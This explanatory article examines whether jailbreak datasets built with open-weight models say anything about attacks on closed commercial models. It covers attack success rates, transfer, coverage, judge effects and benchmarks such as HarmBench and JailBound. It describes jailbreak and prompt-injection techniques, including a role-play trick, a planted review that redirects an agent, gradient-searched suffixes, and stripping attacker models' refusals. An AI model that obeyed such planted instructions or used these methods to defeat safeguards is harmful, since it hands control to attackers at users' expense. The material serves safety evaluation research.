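# Do attack datasets built with open-weight models represent attacks on closed commercial models?

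## What attack datasets are and which models they come from

An attack dataset is a stored collection of inputs meant to make a large language model break its rules or its user's instructions. Developers train these models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with weapons or fraud, and researchers collect inputs that get around this training to measure how well it works. They do much of the collecting on open-weight models, which anyone can download. But many readers of the results want to know about closed models such as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini, which nobody outside the companies can download.

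### Open-weight and closed models

A language model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers set during training, usually billions of them. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, run and modify. Outsiders can use a closed model only through its provider's product or programming interface.

*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) draws the distinction more strictly. By its definition, an open-weight model comes with its complete weights, a description of its architecture, and enough code to compute the probability of every possible output for a given input. A closed model takes in text, runs it through a hidden procedure and returns text. That procedure may include pre-processing, more than one model, and post-processing, so someone who types a prompt into ChatGPT cannot tell how many programs process it.

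More than half of the commercially available foundation models in 2025 were open-weight, according to the OECD figures in *Balancing innovation transparency and risk in open weight models*. *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025) notes that the strongest models were closed, though the second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put the best open-weight models less than a year behind them.

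Open-weight models give attackers, and researchers simulating attacks, more access than closed models do. Anyone with the parameters can run the model as often as their hardware allows, unobserved, on a copy that never changes. They can also compute gradients, which show how small changes to each piece of a prompt would make a chosen answer more likely. A program can use these gradients to revise the prompt step by step towards one that works. Users of a closed model pay for queries and get text back, and the provider can log what they send, close their accounts and replace the model.

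Security researchers call the first situation white-box access and the second black-box access. Grey-box access lies in between. For example, the provider might also return the probabilities behind an answer. Most third-party evaluations are black-box, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). This limits what they can establish, because queries alone cannot efficiently cover the enormous number of possible inputs. The result then depends on which techniques the evaluator tried, as *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) points out.

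### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker. Suppose a bakery's developers have trained a cooking assistant never to reveal the recipe for the house cake. A user asks for the recipe and the assistant refuses. The user then asks for a short play in which a retired baker reads the recipe aloud to her apprentice, and the assistant writes the play, recipe included. Both requests seek the same forbidden content, but the second asks for it as part of a story. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), from an industry and academic consortium, distinguishes the hazard, which is the harmful outcome, from the attack, which is the mechanism that brings it about, such as role-play, encoding or an instruction to ignore earlier rules. The same attack can be used for many hazards.

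In a prompt injection, the user is the victim. The target is usually an agent, a model that can act through tools such as a browser or an email account. For example, a user asks an agent to read some hotel reviews and pick the best hotel. One review contains a line telling AI assistants to recommend the Hotel Aurora whatever the other reviews say. If the agent obeys, whoever wrote the review has taken control of the user's task. AgentDojo and WASP are two test suites for these attacks. WASP separately counts attacks that only divert the agent from its task and attacks that achieve the attacker's goal.

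### The life of an attack

Suppose a researcher asks an open-weight model, the generator, to write fifty variants of the stage-play trick. A person can also write the variants. The researcher sends all fifty to another open-weight model, the source model, and collects the answers. A judge (a person, a simple program or another language model) marks each answer and finds the recipe in eight of them. The researcher saves those eight variants in a file and discards the other forty-two. A year later, somebody at another organisation downloads the file and sends the eight prompts, unchanged, to a closed model. This is the target model, the one they want to make a claim about. It played no part in writing, testing or selecting the prompts, so some of the discarded forty-two might have worked on it.

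*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the same process. A jailbreaking method takes in a system, a set of harmful requests and a judge, and produces a set of transformations to apply to such requests. The attack is direct if that system is also the one under evaluation, and a transfer attack if it is not. Real pipelines often use closely related models in several roles. In *JailBound*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a fine-tuned version of the open-weight Qwen2.5-14B to write the attacks and a sibling of it as the source model. They then replay the resulting attacks on other models, including Claude, GPT and Gemini.

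The source model can also be easy to overlook. Maple and colleagues took all their attacks from published papers, practitioners' reports and community submissions. But a published attack has many possible settings, so the team tried each on three open-weight models and kept the settings that succeeded most often. They then excluded any model used to make or tune the attacks from the models under test, because it might look worse than the others. (They missed one, a small Qwen model, and warn that its measured weakness may be too high.) Excluding these models makes sense only if attacks work better on the models used to make or tune them than on other models.

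Public datasets record different stages of an attack. Some contain only goals, which are things a model should refuse to do, and leave the user to build the attacks. Others contain finished prompts. *The Art of the Jailbreak* (2026) lists several public datasets: JailbreakBench with 100 misuse behaviours, Do Anything Now with 46,800 prompts and responses, and WildJailbreak with 262,000 samples. Its own dataset has 114,000 jailbreaks, but that is the product of 912 strategies and 125 starting requests, so a dataset's size is a poor guide to its variety.

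### Success, transfer and coverage

The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of attempts, or of attack goals, that the judge marks as successful. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, write it for a single harmful behaviour *y* as

ASR = (1/N) × Σ c(f(xᵢ), y)

where the xᵢ are N attack prompts, f(xᵢ) is the target model's answer to each, and c is a judge that returns 1 if the answer exhibits the behaviour and 0 if it does not.

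Researchers choose nearly everything that goes into the ASR formula. Success may mean that the model did not refuse, that it made a real attempt to help, or that it delivered what the attacker wanted. Maple and colleagues give these differing definitions as one reason why they could not always reproduce published rates. Mazeika and colleagues found that, with the simple word-matching judges of earlier work, changing the length at which they cut off the model's answers could alone change the ASR by up to 30%. The choice of model has the most obvious effect. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) tests seven open models, and before any of the study's manipulations, the ASR was 14% on one Llama 2 model and above 80% on several others. A dataset therefore has no ASR of its own, because the rate also depends on the model and the judge.

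Success rates also depend on whether they are measured per attempt or per goal. The *International AI Safety Report* update said that sophisticated attackers got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. If the attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, a success rate of about 7% per attempt would produce that figure.

Two further quantities matter when the source and target models differ. The transfer rate is the share of the attacks that worked on the source model which also work, unchanged, on the target model. Coverage is the share of the attacks that work on the target model which the dataset contains. Write S for the attacks that worked on the source, T for all the attacks that work on the target, and D for the dataset:

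transfer rate = |S ∩ T| / |S|

coverage = |D ∩ T| / |T|

In a hypothetical dataset of 200 attacks that all worked on the source model, 60 also work on the target, so the transfer rate is 30%. If 6,000 attacks in total would work on the target, the coverage is 1%. Anyone who can query the target can measure the transfer rate, but measuring coverage requires the total number of attacks that would work on it, which nobody knows.

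### What people do with the datasets

The simplest use of an attack dataset is to score a model. Maple and colleagues sent 264 harmful requests to eight open-weight models, first unaltered and then as jailbreaks, and the share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. Researchers can also use scores to compare models or attacks, but Chouldechova and colleagues warn that this is less straightforward than it seems. If one attack succeeds 65% of the time and another 40%, the first did better on that test. The claim that it is the better attack is about an estimand, the exact quantity that the measured number is meant to estimate, and two studies with different judges or different numbers of attempts may be estimating different quantities.

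Developers also train on attacks. Mazeika and colleagues trained a model against a pool of prompts that they kept updating with GCG. This method uses gradients to find a string of characters that, when added to a request, makes the model more likely to comply. GCG attacks succeeded on the trained model about 6% of the time, compared with 30% or more on the next most resistant models. The training helped much less against two methods in which a second language model keeps rewording the request. These succeeded 48% and 61% of the time, compared with 59% and 67% on a similar model without the training. The choice of attacks in the training set can therefore determine which attacks a defence stops.

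The same is true of filters and other defences that sit outside the model. *AlcaTRAz* (2026) describes a defence that reads only the prompt and the answer, so it could in principle work with any model. Its developers derived its rules from 230 prompts and tested it on 33 open-weight models and no closed ones, citing reproducibility and the limits proprietary systems place on large-scale safety testing.

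Finally, attack datasets support claims about safety. Maple and colleagues list decisions to buy or release a model and reports to regulators as uses for benchmarks like theirs. The difference between the source and target models matters most for these uses, because buyers and regulators often ask about closed models.

### HarmBench, an early benchmark with both kinds of model

Some benchmarks have tested open-weight and closed models side by side. The standard example is HarmBench, from early 2024, which combined 510 harmful behaviours with 18 attack methods and ran them on 33 models, 24 open-weight and nine closed. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so its figures are out of date, but its design still shows what an evaluator can and cannot do with each kind of model.

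HarmBench distinguishes attacks by the access they need to the target: none (replay of stored prompts), queries, or parameters. The main table of text attacks has sixteen columns, and for every closed model eight of them are blank. Most of the missing methods need gradients or probabilities from the model under attack. A few of the remaining figures, each the percentage of attack prompts judged successful, are these:

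| Target model | Plain request, no attack | GCG run on the target itself | GCG strings found on Llama 2 and Vicuna | PAIR run on the target itself | TAP prompts found on GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B (open) | 19.8 | 67.0 | 54.9 | 47.5 | 62.1 |
| Llama 2 13B (open) | 2.8 | 30.0 | 16.4 | 15.0 | 8.0 |
| GPT-4 0613 (closed) | 21.0 | – | 22.0 | 39.3 | 54.8 |
| Gemini Pro (closed) | 18.0 | – | 18.0 | 35.1 | 31.2 |
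| Claude 2 (closed) | 2.0 | – | 2.7 | 4.8 | 0.8 |

PAIR and TAP, the two rewording methods, are adaptive attacks, in which the attacker revises each attempt based on how the target responds.

The GCG strings came from four open-weight models, and on GPT-4 they succeeded 22.0% of the time. That looks like a fair amount of transfer until one reads the first column: simply asking worked 21.0% of the time. On Gemini Pro the two figures are identical. An evaluator who had only the stored strings might have concluded that attacks hardly affected GPT-4, while PAIR, working on GPT-4 directly, nearly doubled the rate. (None of these figures is a transfer rate in the sense above, because they count every stored prompt, including those that failed on the source models.)

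Mixtral, an open-weight model, wrote the prompts in the last column, but the source model and judge were both GPT-4, a closed model. The prompts worked well on GPT-4 and even better on the open-weight Vicuna, but almost never on Claude 2. So building a dataset with one closed model as the source does not guarantee that it is informative about others. Some of Claude 2's resistance may have come from filters in Anthropic's interface, which the researchers could not switch off.

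More than two years later, the mixed design is still not standard. The 2026 MLCommons benchmark covers only open-weight systems and defers closed ones to later versions. Even small differences between source and target can matter. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) compares small models from separate training runs on the same data recipe and finds that a jailbreak that breaks one may not break another. A commercial model differs from the usual source models in its data, its developer, its size and the product built around it. Whether open-weight attacks can represent attacks on such a model depends partly on which of several meanings of "represent" is used, but every version of the problem starts with what an evaluator may conclude about a closed model from attacks produced without it.

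## What it would mean for a dataset to be representative

Maple and colleagues call the attacks in the MLCommons benchmark representative. Their taxonomy sorts single-message jailbreaks into eight categories, which are subdivided into 17 mechanisms. By their definition, a representative benchmark in principle has at least one attack for each mechanism, while version 1.0 has at least one for each category. This is a sensible way to sample known techniques, but it doesn't show whether those attacks work on Claude or GPT, or whether the attacks that do work there use any of the 17 mechanisms.

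Someone who calls a dataset representative of attacks on a closed model could be making any of four claims:

- Transfer: the attacks in the dataset work on the closed model.
- Coverage: the dataset contains the attacks that work on the closed model.
- Ranking: models or defences that do better on the dataset really are harder to attack.
- Resemblance: the dataset looks like what real attackers send.

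These claims need different evidence, and a dataset can satisfy one while failing another.

### Transfer and coverage

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 attacks that all worked on an open-weight source model, and 300 of them also work on a closed model. Its transfer rate is 30%. If 3,000 attacks in total would work on the closed model, including those nobody has found, its coverage is 10%. A second dataset has 100 attacks, 90 of which work on the closed model, so its transfer rate is 90% but its coverage is 3%. An evaluator can measure only the transfer rates, which make the second dataset look three times as good even though it covers fewer of the attacks that would work.

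An evaluator can raise a dataset's transfer rate by deleting failed attacks. If the evaluator deletes the 700 attacks that failed on the closed model, the larger dataset's transfer rate rises to 100%, but its coverage stays at 10% because only new working attacks can raise coverage.

The transfer rate matters if the worry is that a criminal will download the dataset and paste its contents into a chatbot. Someone who wants to train a filter on the dataset, or to conclude that a model is safe because none of the attacks worked on it, needs coverage.

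Measuring coverage also requires a rule for when two prompts count as the same attack. People can reword a jailbreak endlessly, so if every wording counts as a separate attack, any dataset covers almost none of them. If only different mechanisms count as separate attacks, there might be a few dozen, and a modest dataset could cover most of them. Maple and colleagues count by mechanism, which makes their aim achievable, but a model may resist one wording of an attack and comply with another.

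### Ranking

A dataset can do badly on both rates and still put models in the right order. Take three invented closed models and another dataset of 1,000 attacks that all worked on the source model:

| Closed model | Attacks that would work on it | Stored attacks that work on it | Transfer rate | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2,000 | 20 | 2% | 1% |
| B | 5,000 | 50 | 5% | 1% |
| C | 9,000 | 90 | 9% | 1% |

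Suppose a dataset has equal coverage for every model, meaning it contains the same share of the attacks that would work on each one. The number of stored attacks that work on a model equals that share times the total number that would work on it. The dataset therefore ranks the models correctly, however low its coverage is, if the total number of attacks that would work is a fair measure of vulnerability.

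The dataset can misrank models when its coverage differs between them. Suppose the developer of model C trains it on the public dataset and blocks 80 of the 90 attacks. About 8,900 others still work, so C remains the easiest model to attack. But only ten stored attacks now succeed, so C moves from last place to first in the dataset's ranking. A model that resembles the source model can rank too low, because the dataset contains an unusually large share of its weaknesses.

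Robustness rankings sometimes hold when attacks built against one model are replayed on others. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public prompt-injection competition in which the Claude family remained the most robust when the organisers tried attacks across models. Such a result is more convincing when the attacks come from many source models, because no single model's weaknesses then dominate the set.

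### Resemblance to real attackers

Most attack datasets do not start from observed attacks. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 practitioners who design, build or reuse these datasets. Some wanted to study jailbreaks "in the wild", and others wanted to fill technical or regulatory gaps. In general, though, people in this field write prompts to provoke failures, whereas many other datasets record what people would do anyway.

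It is hard to measure how far the results are from real use. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compared the prompts in HarmBench and AdvBench, an older set of harmful requests, with 9,089 real user queries. On a measure based on shared vocabulary, benchmark prompts scored 0.18 for similarity to one another and 0.057 for similarity to the user queries. But most of those users were not attacking anything, so the benchmarks could be far from ordinary conversation and still close to real attacks, which is what their designers want. Checking this would require a large public collection of prompts from real attacks, and Kaur, who works at a security company's research lab, knows of none.

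Even a perfect copy of real attack traffic might have poor coverage. Real attackers presumably send many crude prompts that fail, and the few that matter most could be too rare to show up in a sample. Resemblance to real traffic is useful instead for measuring how often a model misbehaves in practice. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, a model gives in to more requests about crime than about adult content. The crime requests in the test may have been easier. But if both sets of requests come from actual use, the comparison shows which type of harmful request the model gives in to more often in practice, whatever their difficulty.

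### What an attack success rate estimates

Each of the four claims goes beyond the tested prompts. Chouldechova and colleagues provide a way to state such claims precisely. They borrow it from measurement theory in the social sciences, where researchers have long had to measure concepts like democracy that have no natural unit.

They ask evaluators to begin with a threat model, which has three parts. The success criteria define which answers count as a win for the attacker. The goal distribution defines which harmful requests are of interest and how often each comes up. The conditions define what the attacker has to work with, including their access to the target, their resources and how they build the attack. Given these, and a rule for combining repeated attempts, the evaluator can write down the estimand. For a single attempt per request with a fixed jailbreak, it is

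α = Pr[ s(L(τ(P)), P) = 1 ], with P drawn from G

Here G is the goal distribution and P is a harmful request drawn from it. The jailbreak τ turns P into the prompt the attacker sends, L gives the target model's answer, and s is 1 if that answer meets the success criteria and 0 otherwise.

The measured ASR is only an estimate of α, because the evaluator uses a finite list of requests in place of G and a fallible judge in place of s.

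Chouldechova and colleagues then set two conditions that together make a comparison of ASRs meaningful. The first is conceptual coherence, which requires the estimands to be worth comparing for the claim in question. In their example, a medical trial fails this condition because it compares two-year survival on a new treatment with three-year survival on the old one. Adding patients would make both figures more precise but would not improve the comparison. The second condition is measurement validity, which requires each ASR to measure its estimand accurately.

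Attack datasets often lack validity because their requests are not harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed a published set of 160 requests that were supposed to violate AI companies' usage policies. One asks for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that answering the ten requests in the political category would clearly violate OpenAI's policy in one case, be borderline in seven and be clearly acceptable in two. The original study had reported an attack success rate above 80% for this category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, as evidence that jailbreaks defeated the policy.

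Judges also introduce errors, which can differ between target models. In one comparison cited by Chouldechova and colleagues, the attack success rate was 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a rule-based judge, but 64% and 36% with a ChatGPT judge. The choice of judge alone can therefore reverse a ranking, although an evaluator who knows how often a judge errs on each model can correct for those errors.

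### One answer against 392

Chouldechova and colleagues' most detailed example of incoherence comes from a 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues, which introduced a method called Generation Exploitation. The method leaves the harmful request unchanged and varies the settings that control how randomly a model chooses its words. On Llama 2 13B Chat, Huang and colleagues reported an ASR of 89% for this method and 31% for GCG, the gradient-based search for strings, and concluded that their method was more effective.

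The two figures came from different procedures. For GCG, Huang and colleagues ran 500 steps of search on each request and then generated one answer. For their own method, they tried 49 settings and generated eight answers with each, or 392 per request. A scoring model then picked the most promising answer for the judge to mark. The 31% therefore estimates how often a single answer is harmful, while the 89% estimates, in effect, how often at least one answer in 392 is.

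If each answer independently has a probability p of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful answer in K tries is

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

With p at 1% and K at 392, this comes to 98%. If every request had the same p, a value of 0.56% would be enough to produce the reported 89%. This doesn't prove that GCG is the better method. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest testing that by giving GCG a similar number of chances, for example by trying 392 of the 500 strings it produces on the way to its final one.

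They also reran the experiment on two Llama 2 models with 100 requests, this time drawing 49 answers per request at every setting. The one-answer ASR stayed near 20% at almost all settings, so the settings that supposedly made the model vulnerable hardly changed how often it gave a harmful answer. But the share of requests with at least one harmful answer in 49 rose as the answers became more random. Randomness made many requests less likely to succeed, but it gave others a small chance when they previously had almost none. A request with a 2% chance of success per answer has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 49 answers.

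Simply repeating a request can be a strong attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sent each of the 160 policy requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times, without a jailbreak and with a setting that made its output very random. They got at least one answer judged harmful for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in the original study had reached 88% on the same model with about 50 attempts. The judges differed, so the five-point gap means little, but most of the other methods had scored below 60%.

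The number of tries also affects transfer and coverage. An attack that succeeds once in a hundred tries will probably work on the closed model if the evaluator sends it 392 times, but probably not if they send it once. The 300 and the 3,000 in the invented example are meaningful only once the evaluator has fixed the number of tries.

### Direct attacks and replayed attacks

For open-weight datasets, the most important condition is whether the attacker builds the attack on the target itself. Suppose an evaluator runs an attack method directly on an open-weight model and gets an ASR of 60%, then sends the resulting prompts, unchanged, to a closed model and gets 20%. If both results are labeled "ASR", the closed model looks three times as safe, even though the attack method was never run on it directly.

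But the 60% estimates how often an attacker succeeds when they can work directly on the target model, while the 20% estimates how often they succeed with attacks prepared on another model and never adjusted to the target's answers. Even if the closed model were as vulnerable as the open one, its figure would probably be lower, because the attacks were made for a different model. Wu and colleagues tested closed models only with replayed attacks, but they tested the open-weight Llama-3.1-8B both ways. Its average score was 54.0% for direct attacks and 41.2% for replayed ones. Because the model was the same both times, its safety can't explain the 13-point difference.

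A low attack success rate on a closed model can also have other causes, such as a separate filter that the provider runs on the model's inputs or outputs. *ChannelGuard* (2026) therefore recommends that evaluators report what stopped each attack.

If an evaluator replays the same prompts on both models, the same number of times and with the same judge, the two attack success rates estimate comparable quantities. They can then support the narrow claim that one model resists these stored prompts better than the other. To claim that the model is harder to attack in general, the evaluator must also assume that the dataset covers a similar share of each model's weaknesses. There is little reason to assume this if the attacks were selected because they worked on open-weight models.

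Replaying stored prompts on a closed model is more informative when the attacks succeed. An attacker with access to the model can try every stored prompt and then adapt the ones that fail. For the same goals and success criteria, their success rate should therefore be at least as high as the replay rate, unless the provider cuts them off. A high replay rate indicates that the model is vulnerable, but a low one could mean either that the model is robust or that the attacks were unsuited to it.

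### Whether one success is enough

Many red-teamers, who attack models to find their weaknesses, would object that they don't need representative samples, because a single successful attack proves that a model can be broken. Chouldechova and colleagues accept this and exempt red teaming that seeks only such proof from their argument, because it produces examples and doesn't try to measure anything.

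Kaur uses probability to argue for existence proofs. Suppose the question is whether any method could make a model produce a certain harmful output. If a test has a 1% chance of a false alarm, a reproduced success multiplies the odds of "yes" by about 100. Finding no successes barely changes the odds, however many prompts the test used, because a model that produces the output only for very rare prompts would almost certainly have passed too. The origin of the attack doesn't matter for this question. If a prompt found on a small open-weight model gets Claude to explain how to make a weapon, then Claude has that weakness, and Anthropic can start fixing it.

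This defence covers less than it seems to. An attack that works on an open-weight model proves only that that model is vulnerable. Whether it also works on GPT is a guess until somebody tries it, and many datasets contain no attacks that have been tested on closed models. Existence proofs also cannot distinguish between models once every model has a known weakness. A buyer choosing between two breakable products wants to know how much effort each attack takes or how often it succeeds. Both are quantities, so measuring them still requires a defined estimand.

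The defence fails most clearly when the attacks do not work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that a red team's failure to find risks does not imply that the risks are low. A failure to find them with a stored dataset is even weaker evidence, because its prompts are fixed, whereas a red team can adapt its inputs to the system it is testing. Kaur's general reason is that a clean result on one distribution of prompts places no limit on the rate of harm under another unless some assumption links the two. The prompts that break the model could all be ones that the test almost never samples but real attackers use constantly. For a dataset built on open-weight models, the linking assumption would have to be that attacks which break the closed model also tend to break the source model, and so had a chance of getting into the dataset.

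How much a failed attack tells us about a model's safety depends on how likely the attack was to succeed on an unsafe model and on a safe one. Kaur considers a red-team campaign that would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and an acceptably safe one 10% of the time. If the campaign fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. With rates of 90% and 85%, they fall by only a third, so a high success rate alone does not make an attack a good test. The same calculation shows why a replay of a stored dataset can be weak evidence of safety even when every attack fails. Suppose the replay would produce at least one success 20% of the time on an unsafe closed model, because most of the attacks suit the source model, and 10% of the time on a safe one. A replay with no successes then lowers the odds that the model is unsafe by about 11%.

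To replace that invented 20% with the real number, an evaluator would have to replay the dataset on a closed model already known to be unsafe, which Kaur calls a positive control. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models for their own tests, but that almost none report how often their attacks succeed on these models.

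## How the datasets are made, and why attacks on closed models are missing

An attack that works on Claude or GPT reaches a public dataset only if someone writes it, tries it on a model, counts it as a success and publishes it. Open-weight models are often used for the first three steps, as the generator that writes the attack, the source model it is tried on and the judge that decides whether it succeeded. Each role affects the dataset's contents differently, though people tend to combine them by saying that a dataset "comes from Llama" or "comes from Qwen". A dataset made with a weak generator will lack attacks that take skill to write, and one made with a single source model will mostly reflect that model's weaknesses. A poor judge discards successful attacks and keeps failed ones.

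### The generator

Stronger language models write better attacks, but they are also harder to attack. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) measured both effects on more than 600 pairs of attacker and target. The attackers were 22 open-weight models from the Llama, Vicuna, Mistral and Qwen2.5 families. The 29 targets included both open-weight models and closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The attackers used four published methods, including PAIR and TAP, on 50 harmful requests from HarmBench. An attack counted as successful if any of up to 25 attempts at a request worked.

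As a rough measure of general ability, the researchers used MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam that covers many academic subjects. An attacker's average success rate rose almost in a straight line with its exam score. For any given target, success fell sharply once the target's score passed the attacker's. If a and t are the two scores, written as fractions, the capability gap is

δ = logit(a) − logit(t), where logit(p) = ln( p / (1 − p) )

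and the median trend across targets is

logit(ASR) = 1.73 δ − 0.79

For an attacker that scores 62%, about the best in the study, the formula gives an ASR of 31% against a target with the same score and 9% against a target that scores 80%. If the attacker scores 80% and the target 62%, the formula gives an ASR of 68%.

This matters for stored attacks because they reflect the generator's skill when they were written, while closed models keep improving. If the attacks in an old dataset rarely work on a new closed model, the generator may have been too weak. Panfilov and colleagues advise providers to retest their existing systems whenever a much stronger open-weight model comes out, and the same reasoning applies to datasets.

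Attacks on four early Llama models succeeded much less often than the formula predicts from exam scores, perhaps because Meta had trained those models more heavily to refuse. The exam is also an indirect measure of skill at attacking. Attackers' success correlated most strongly with its social-science parts, which might mean that good attackers are good at persuasion. Still, the trend for Qwen2.5 targets matched the results on the closed reasoning models well, even though those models weren't used to fit it.

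The kind of generator also affects which attacks a dataset contains. Panfilov and colleagues list some tricks that people discovered and that automated methods don't naturally produce, such as spreading a request over several messages, asking about it in the past tense, and splitting it into pieces. Once found, these tricks carry over well between models. Gradient searches, meanwhile, find effective near-gibberish strings that human red-teamers usually miss. A dataset from a single kind of generator can therefore lack entire types of attack, no matter how many prompts it has.

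One reason generators are so often open-weight is that models with safety training usually refuse to help attack other models, and these refusals are easy to remove when one has the weights. Panfilov and colleagues removed them by fine-tuning their attackers on almost 1,500 harmful examples. They used closed models only as targets.

### The source model

Dataset builders usually keep the attacks that worked on the source model, hoping they will also work on other models. Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Jailbreak Distillation*. They started with 200 harmful requests from HarmBench and ran published attack methods on four small open-weight models (Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and OLMo 2 7B) to produce a large pool of prompts. They then selected prompts from the pool in several ways and tested each selection on models that had not been used to make it, including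 larger, newer and proprietary ones.

The results for single-message attacks, all in percent, include these:

| How the researchers chose prompts from the pool | Average ASR on the held-out models | Pairs of models with clearly different ASRs | Original requests still in the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 53.1 | 86.7 | 95 |
| Most successes on the four source models | 81.8 | 71.1 | 77.5 |
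| Best prompt for each request in turn | 73.3 | 84.4 | 100 |

Success on the four small models predicted success on the held-out models. Choosing prompts that succeeded on the small models raised the average ASR on the held-out models by almost 29 points, without access to them. This is the best evidence here that open-weight source models can stand in for others.

But selecting the most successful prompts had drawbacks. The ten held-out models in this test formed 45 pairs. The random selection clearly separated 39 of them, and the most successful prompts separated only 32. Prompts that break nearly every model are of little use for ranking them. The most successful prompts also covered a narrower set of requests, leaving out 45 of the original 200. The right selection therefore depends on whether the goal is a high transfer rate or a ranking of models.

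An average over ten models is also a poor guide to any one of them. If nine models had an ASR of 91% and a tenth had an ASR of zero, the average would be about 82%. This kind of test also can't measure coverage, because a prompt that would break Claude but none of the four source models gets the lowest possible score in the selection and would almost never get into the dataset.

### The judge

A judge can affect a dataset during the attack itself. In methods such as PAIR, a judge rates each answer, and the generator uses the rating to improve its next attempt. Many researchers have used expensive closed models such as GPT-4 as judges, assuming that better feedback produces better attacks.

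Panfilov and colleagues tested the assumption by running PAIR with two fixed generators, Vicuna 7B and Llama 3 8B, and swapping the judge. When they counted a request as a success if any of its 25 attempts worked, the choice of judge made almost no difference. When they counted only the attempt that the judge had rated highest, stronger judges led to higher success rates. The judge therefore mainly affected which prompt was selected, with little effect on the quality of the prompts generated.

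They conclude that attackers don't need a costly judge, since they can generate many prompts first and sort them later. But the sorting matters to a dataset builder. If the builder saves only the top-rated prompt for each request, a weak judge will often lead them to save the wrong one. Re-scoring the stored answers with a better judge would correct the reported ASR, but it couldn't recover the good prompts the builder discarded.

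### JailBound: Qwen models in every role

Wu and colleagues, who built the JailBound pipeline, used Qwen models in all three roles. They gathered public jailbreak datasets and had a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model label each entry by type of attack, type of harm and subject area. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on the resulting set of about 100,000 examples to write new attacks. The fine-tuned model takes an attack type, a type of harm, a subject area and a harmful request, and writes a prompt. For each test, the researchers used 169 of these prompts, one for each combination they had chosen.

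The next stage is a gradient search on the source model. The program makes small changes to the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model, in directions that make a compliant answer more likely and a refusal less likely. It then converts the result back into text, which weakens the attacks. In one set of comparisons, the ASR fell from 37.1% to 30.3%. The researchers ran two versions of the search. One looks for prompts that score well and keep nearly the same score after small changes, and the other looks for prompts whose score is sensitive to small changes.

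The main judge was Octopus-SEval, a 14-billion-parameter model. The researchers checked some of the results with a Qwen3 judge. For the stable prompts on Qwen2.5-14B, the two judges gave attack success rates of 64.5% and 62.7%. These rates are close, but two judges can agree and both be wrong, and the check didn't include any closed model's answers.

On each of 36 open-weight targets, the researchers could run the search directly. The nine closed models only received attacks that the search had produced on Qwen2.5-14B. These are the percentages that the judge marked as successful:

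| Closed model | Stable prompts | Sensitive prompts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 13.7 | 21.3 | 17.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.1 | 25.5 | 20.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.9 | 29.5 | 24.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.4 | 35.6 | 29.5 |
| GPT-5.1 | 25.5 | 40.3 | 32.9 |
| GPT-4o | 28.1 | 44.5 | 36.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28.9 | 43.5 | 36.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.4 | 46.0 | 39.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38.2 | 56.8 | 47.5 |

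Wu and colleagues call these transfer success rates, but they are ordinary attack success rates, calculated over every prompt from the search, including those that failed on Qwen. The transfer rate as defined earlier could be quite different.

The same attacks had average success rates of 24.0% to 67.7% on the open-weight targets. Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet were below that range, while Gemini 3 Pro had a higher rate than 19 of the 36 open-weight models. This table therefore does not show that closed models as a group resist open-weight attacks. The researchers mention filters, model size and safety training as possible reasons for the differences, but did not test any of them.

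Each figure also comes from only 169 prompts and has no error bars. Chance could move it by about five to eight points in either direction, so the differences within the Claude family may not be real.

The table also lacks a baseline like HarmBench's plain requests, which worked almost as often on GPT-4 as the stored GCG strings did. Wu and colleagues report how often the generator's prompts worked before any search, but only for open-weight models. On Llama 3.1 8B, for example, they worked 21.4% of the time, and the search on Qwen raised this to 41.2%. Without the same figure for Claude, it is unclear how much of its 17.5% to 24.2% comes from the search on Qwen and how much from prompts that would have worked anyway.

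On Qwen2.5-14B itself, the stable prompts had an ASR of 71.6%, compared with 48.4% for the sensitive ones. But the sensitive prompts did better on all 45 other models, open and closed. A dataset builder who kept the version with the higher score on the source model would have kept the one that worked less well on Claude, GPT and Gemini. Wu and colleagues suggest that the stable prompts may fit the source model too closely.

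This seems to conflict with Zhang and colleagues' finding that success on source models predicts success on other models. The most likely explanation is the number of source models. A prompt can work on one model by exploiting a quirk specific to it, but a prompt that works on four models from two companies and a research institute probably relies on something they share. Neither study tested this explanation directly on closed models.

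In JailBound, direct attacks did better than replayed ones on Llama 3.1 8B, but on 17 of the 36 open-weight targets, attacks replayed from Qwen did better than attacks from a search on the target itself. On Qwen2.5-32B, the direct attacks had an average ASR of 20.1% and the replayed ones 56.5%. A search with full access to a model ought to do at least as well as one without it, so the direct search must have worked badly on some targets. A low ASR can therefore reflect a failed search even when researchers have the weights, and a dataset built from such a search will be missing attacks on open-weight models as well as closed ones.

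### How gaps pass from one dataset to the next

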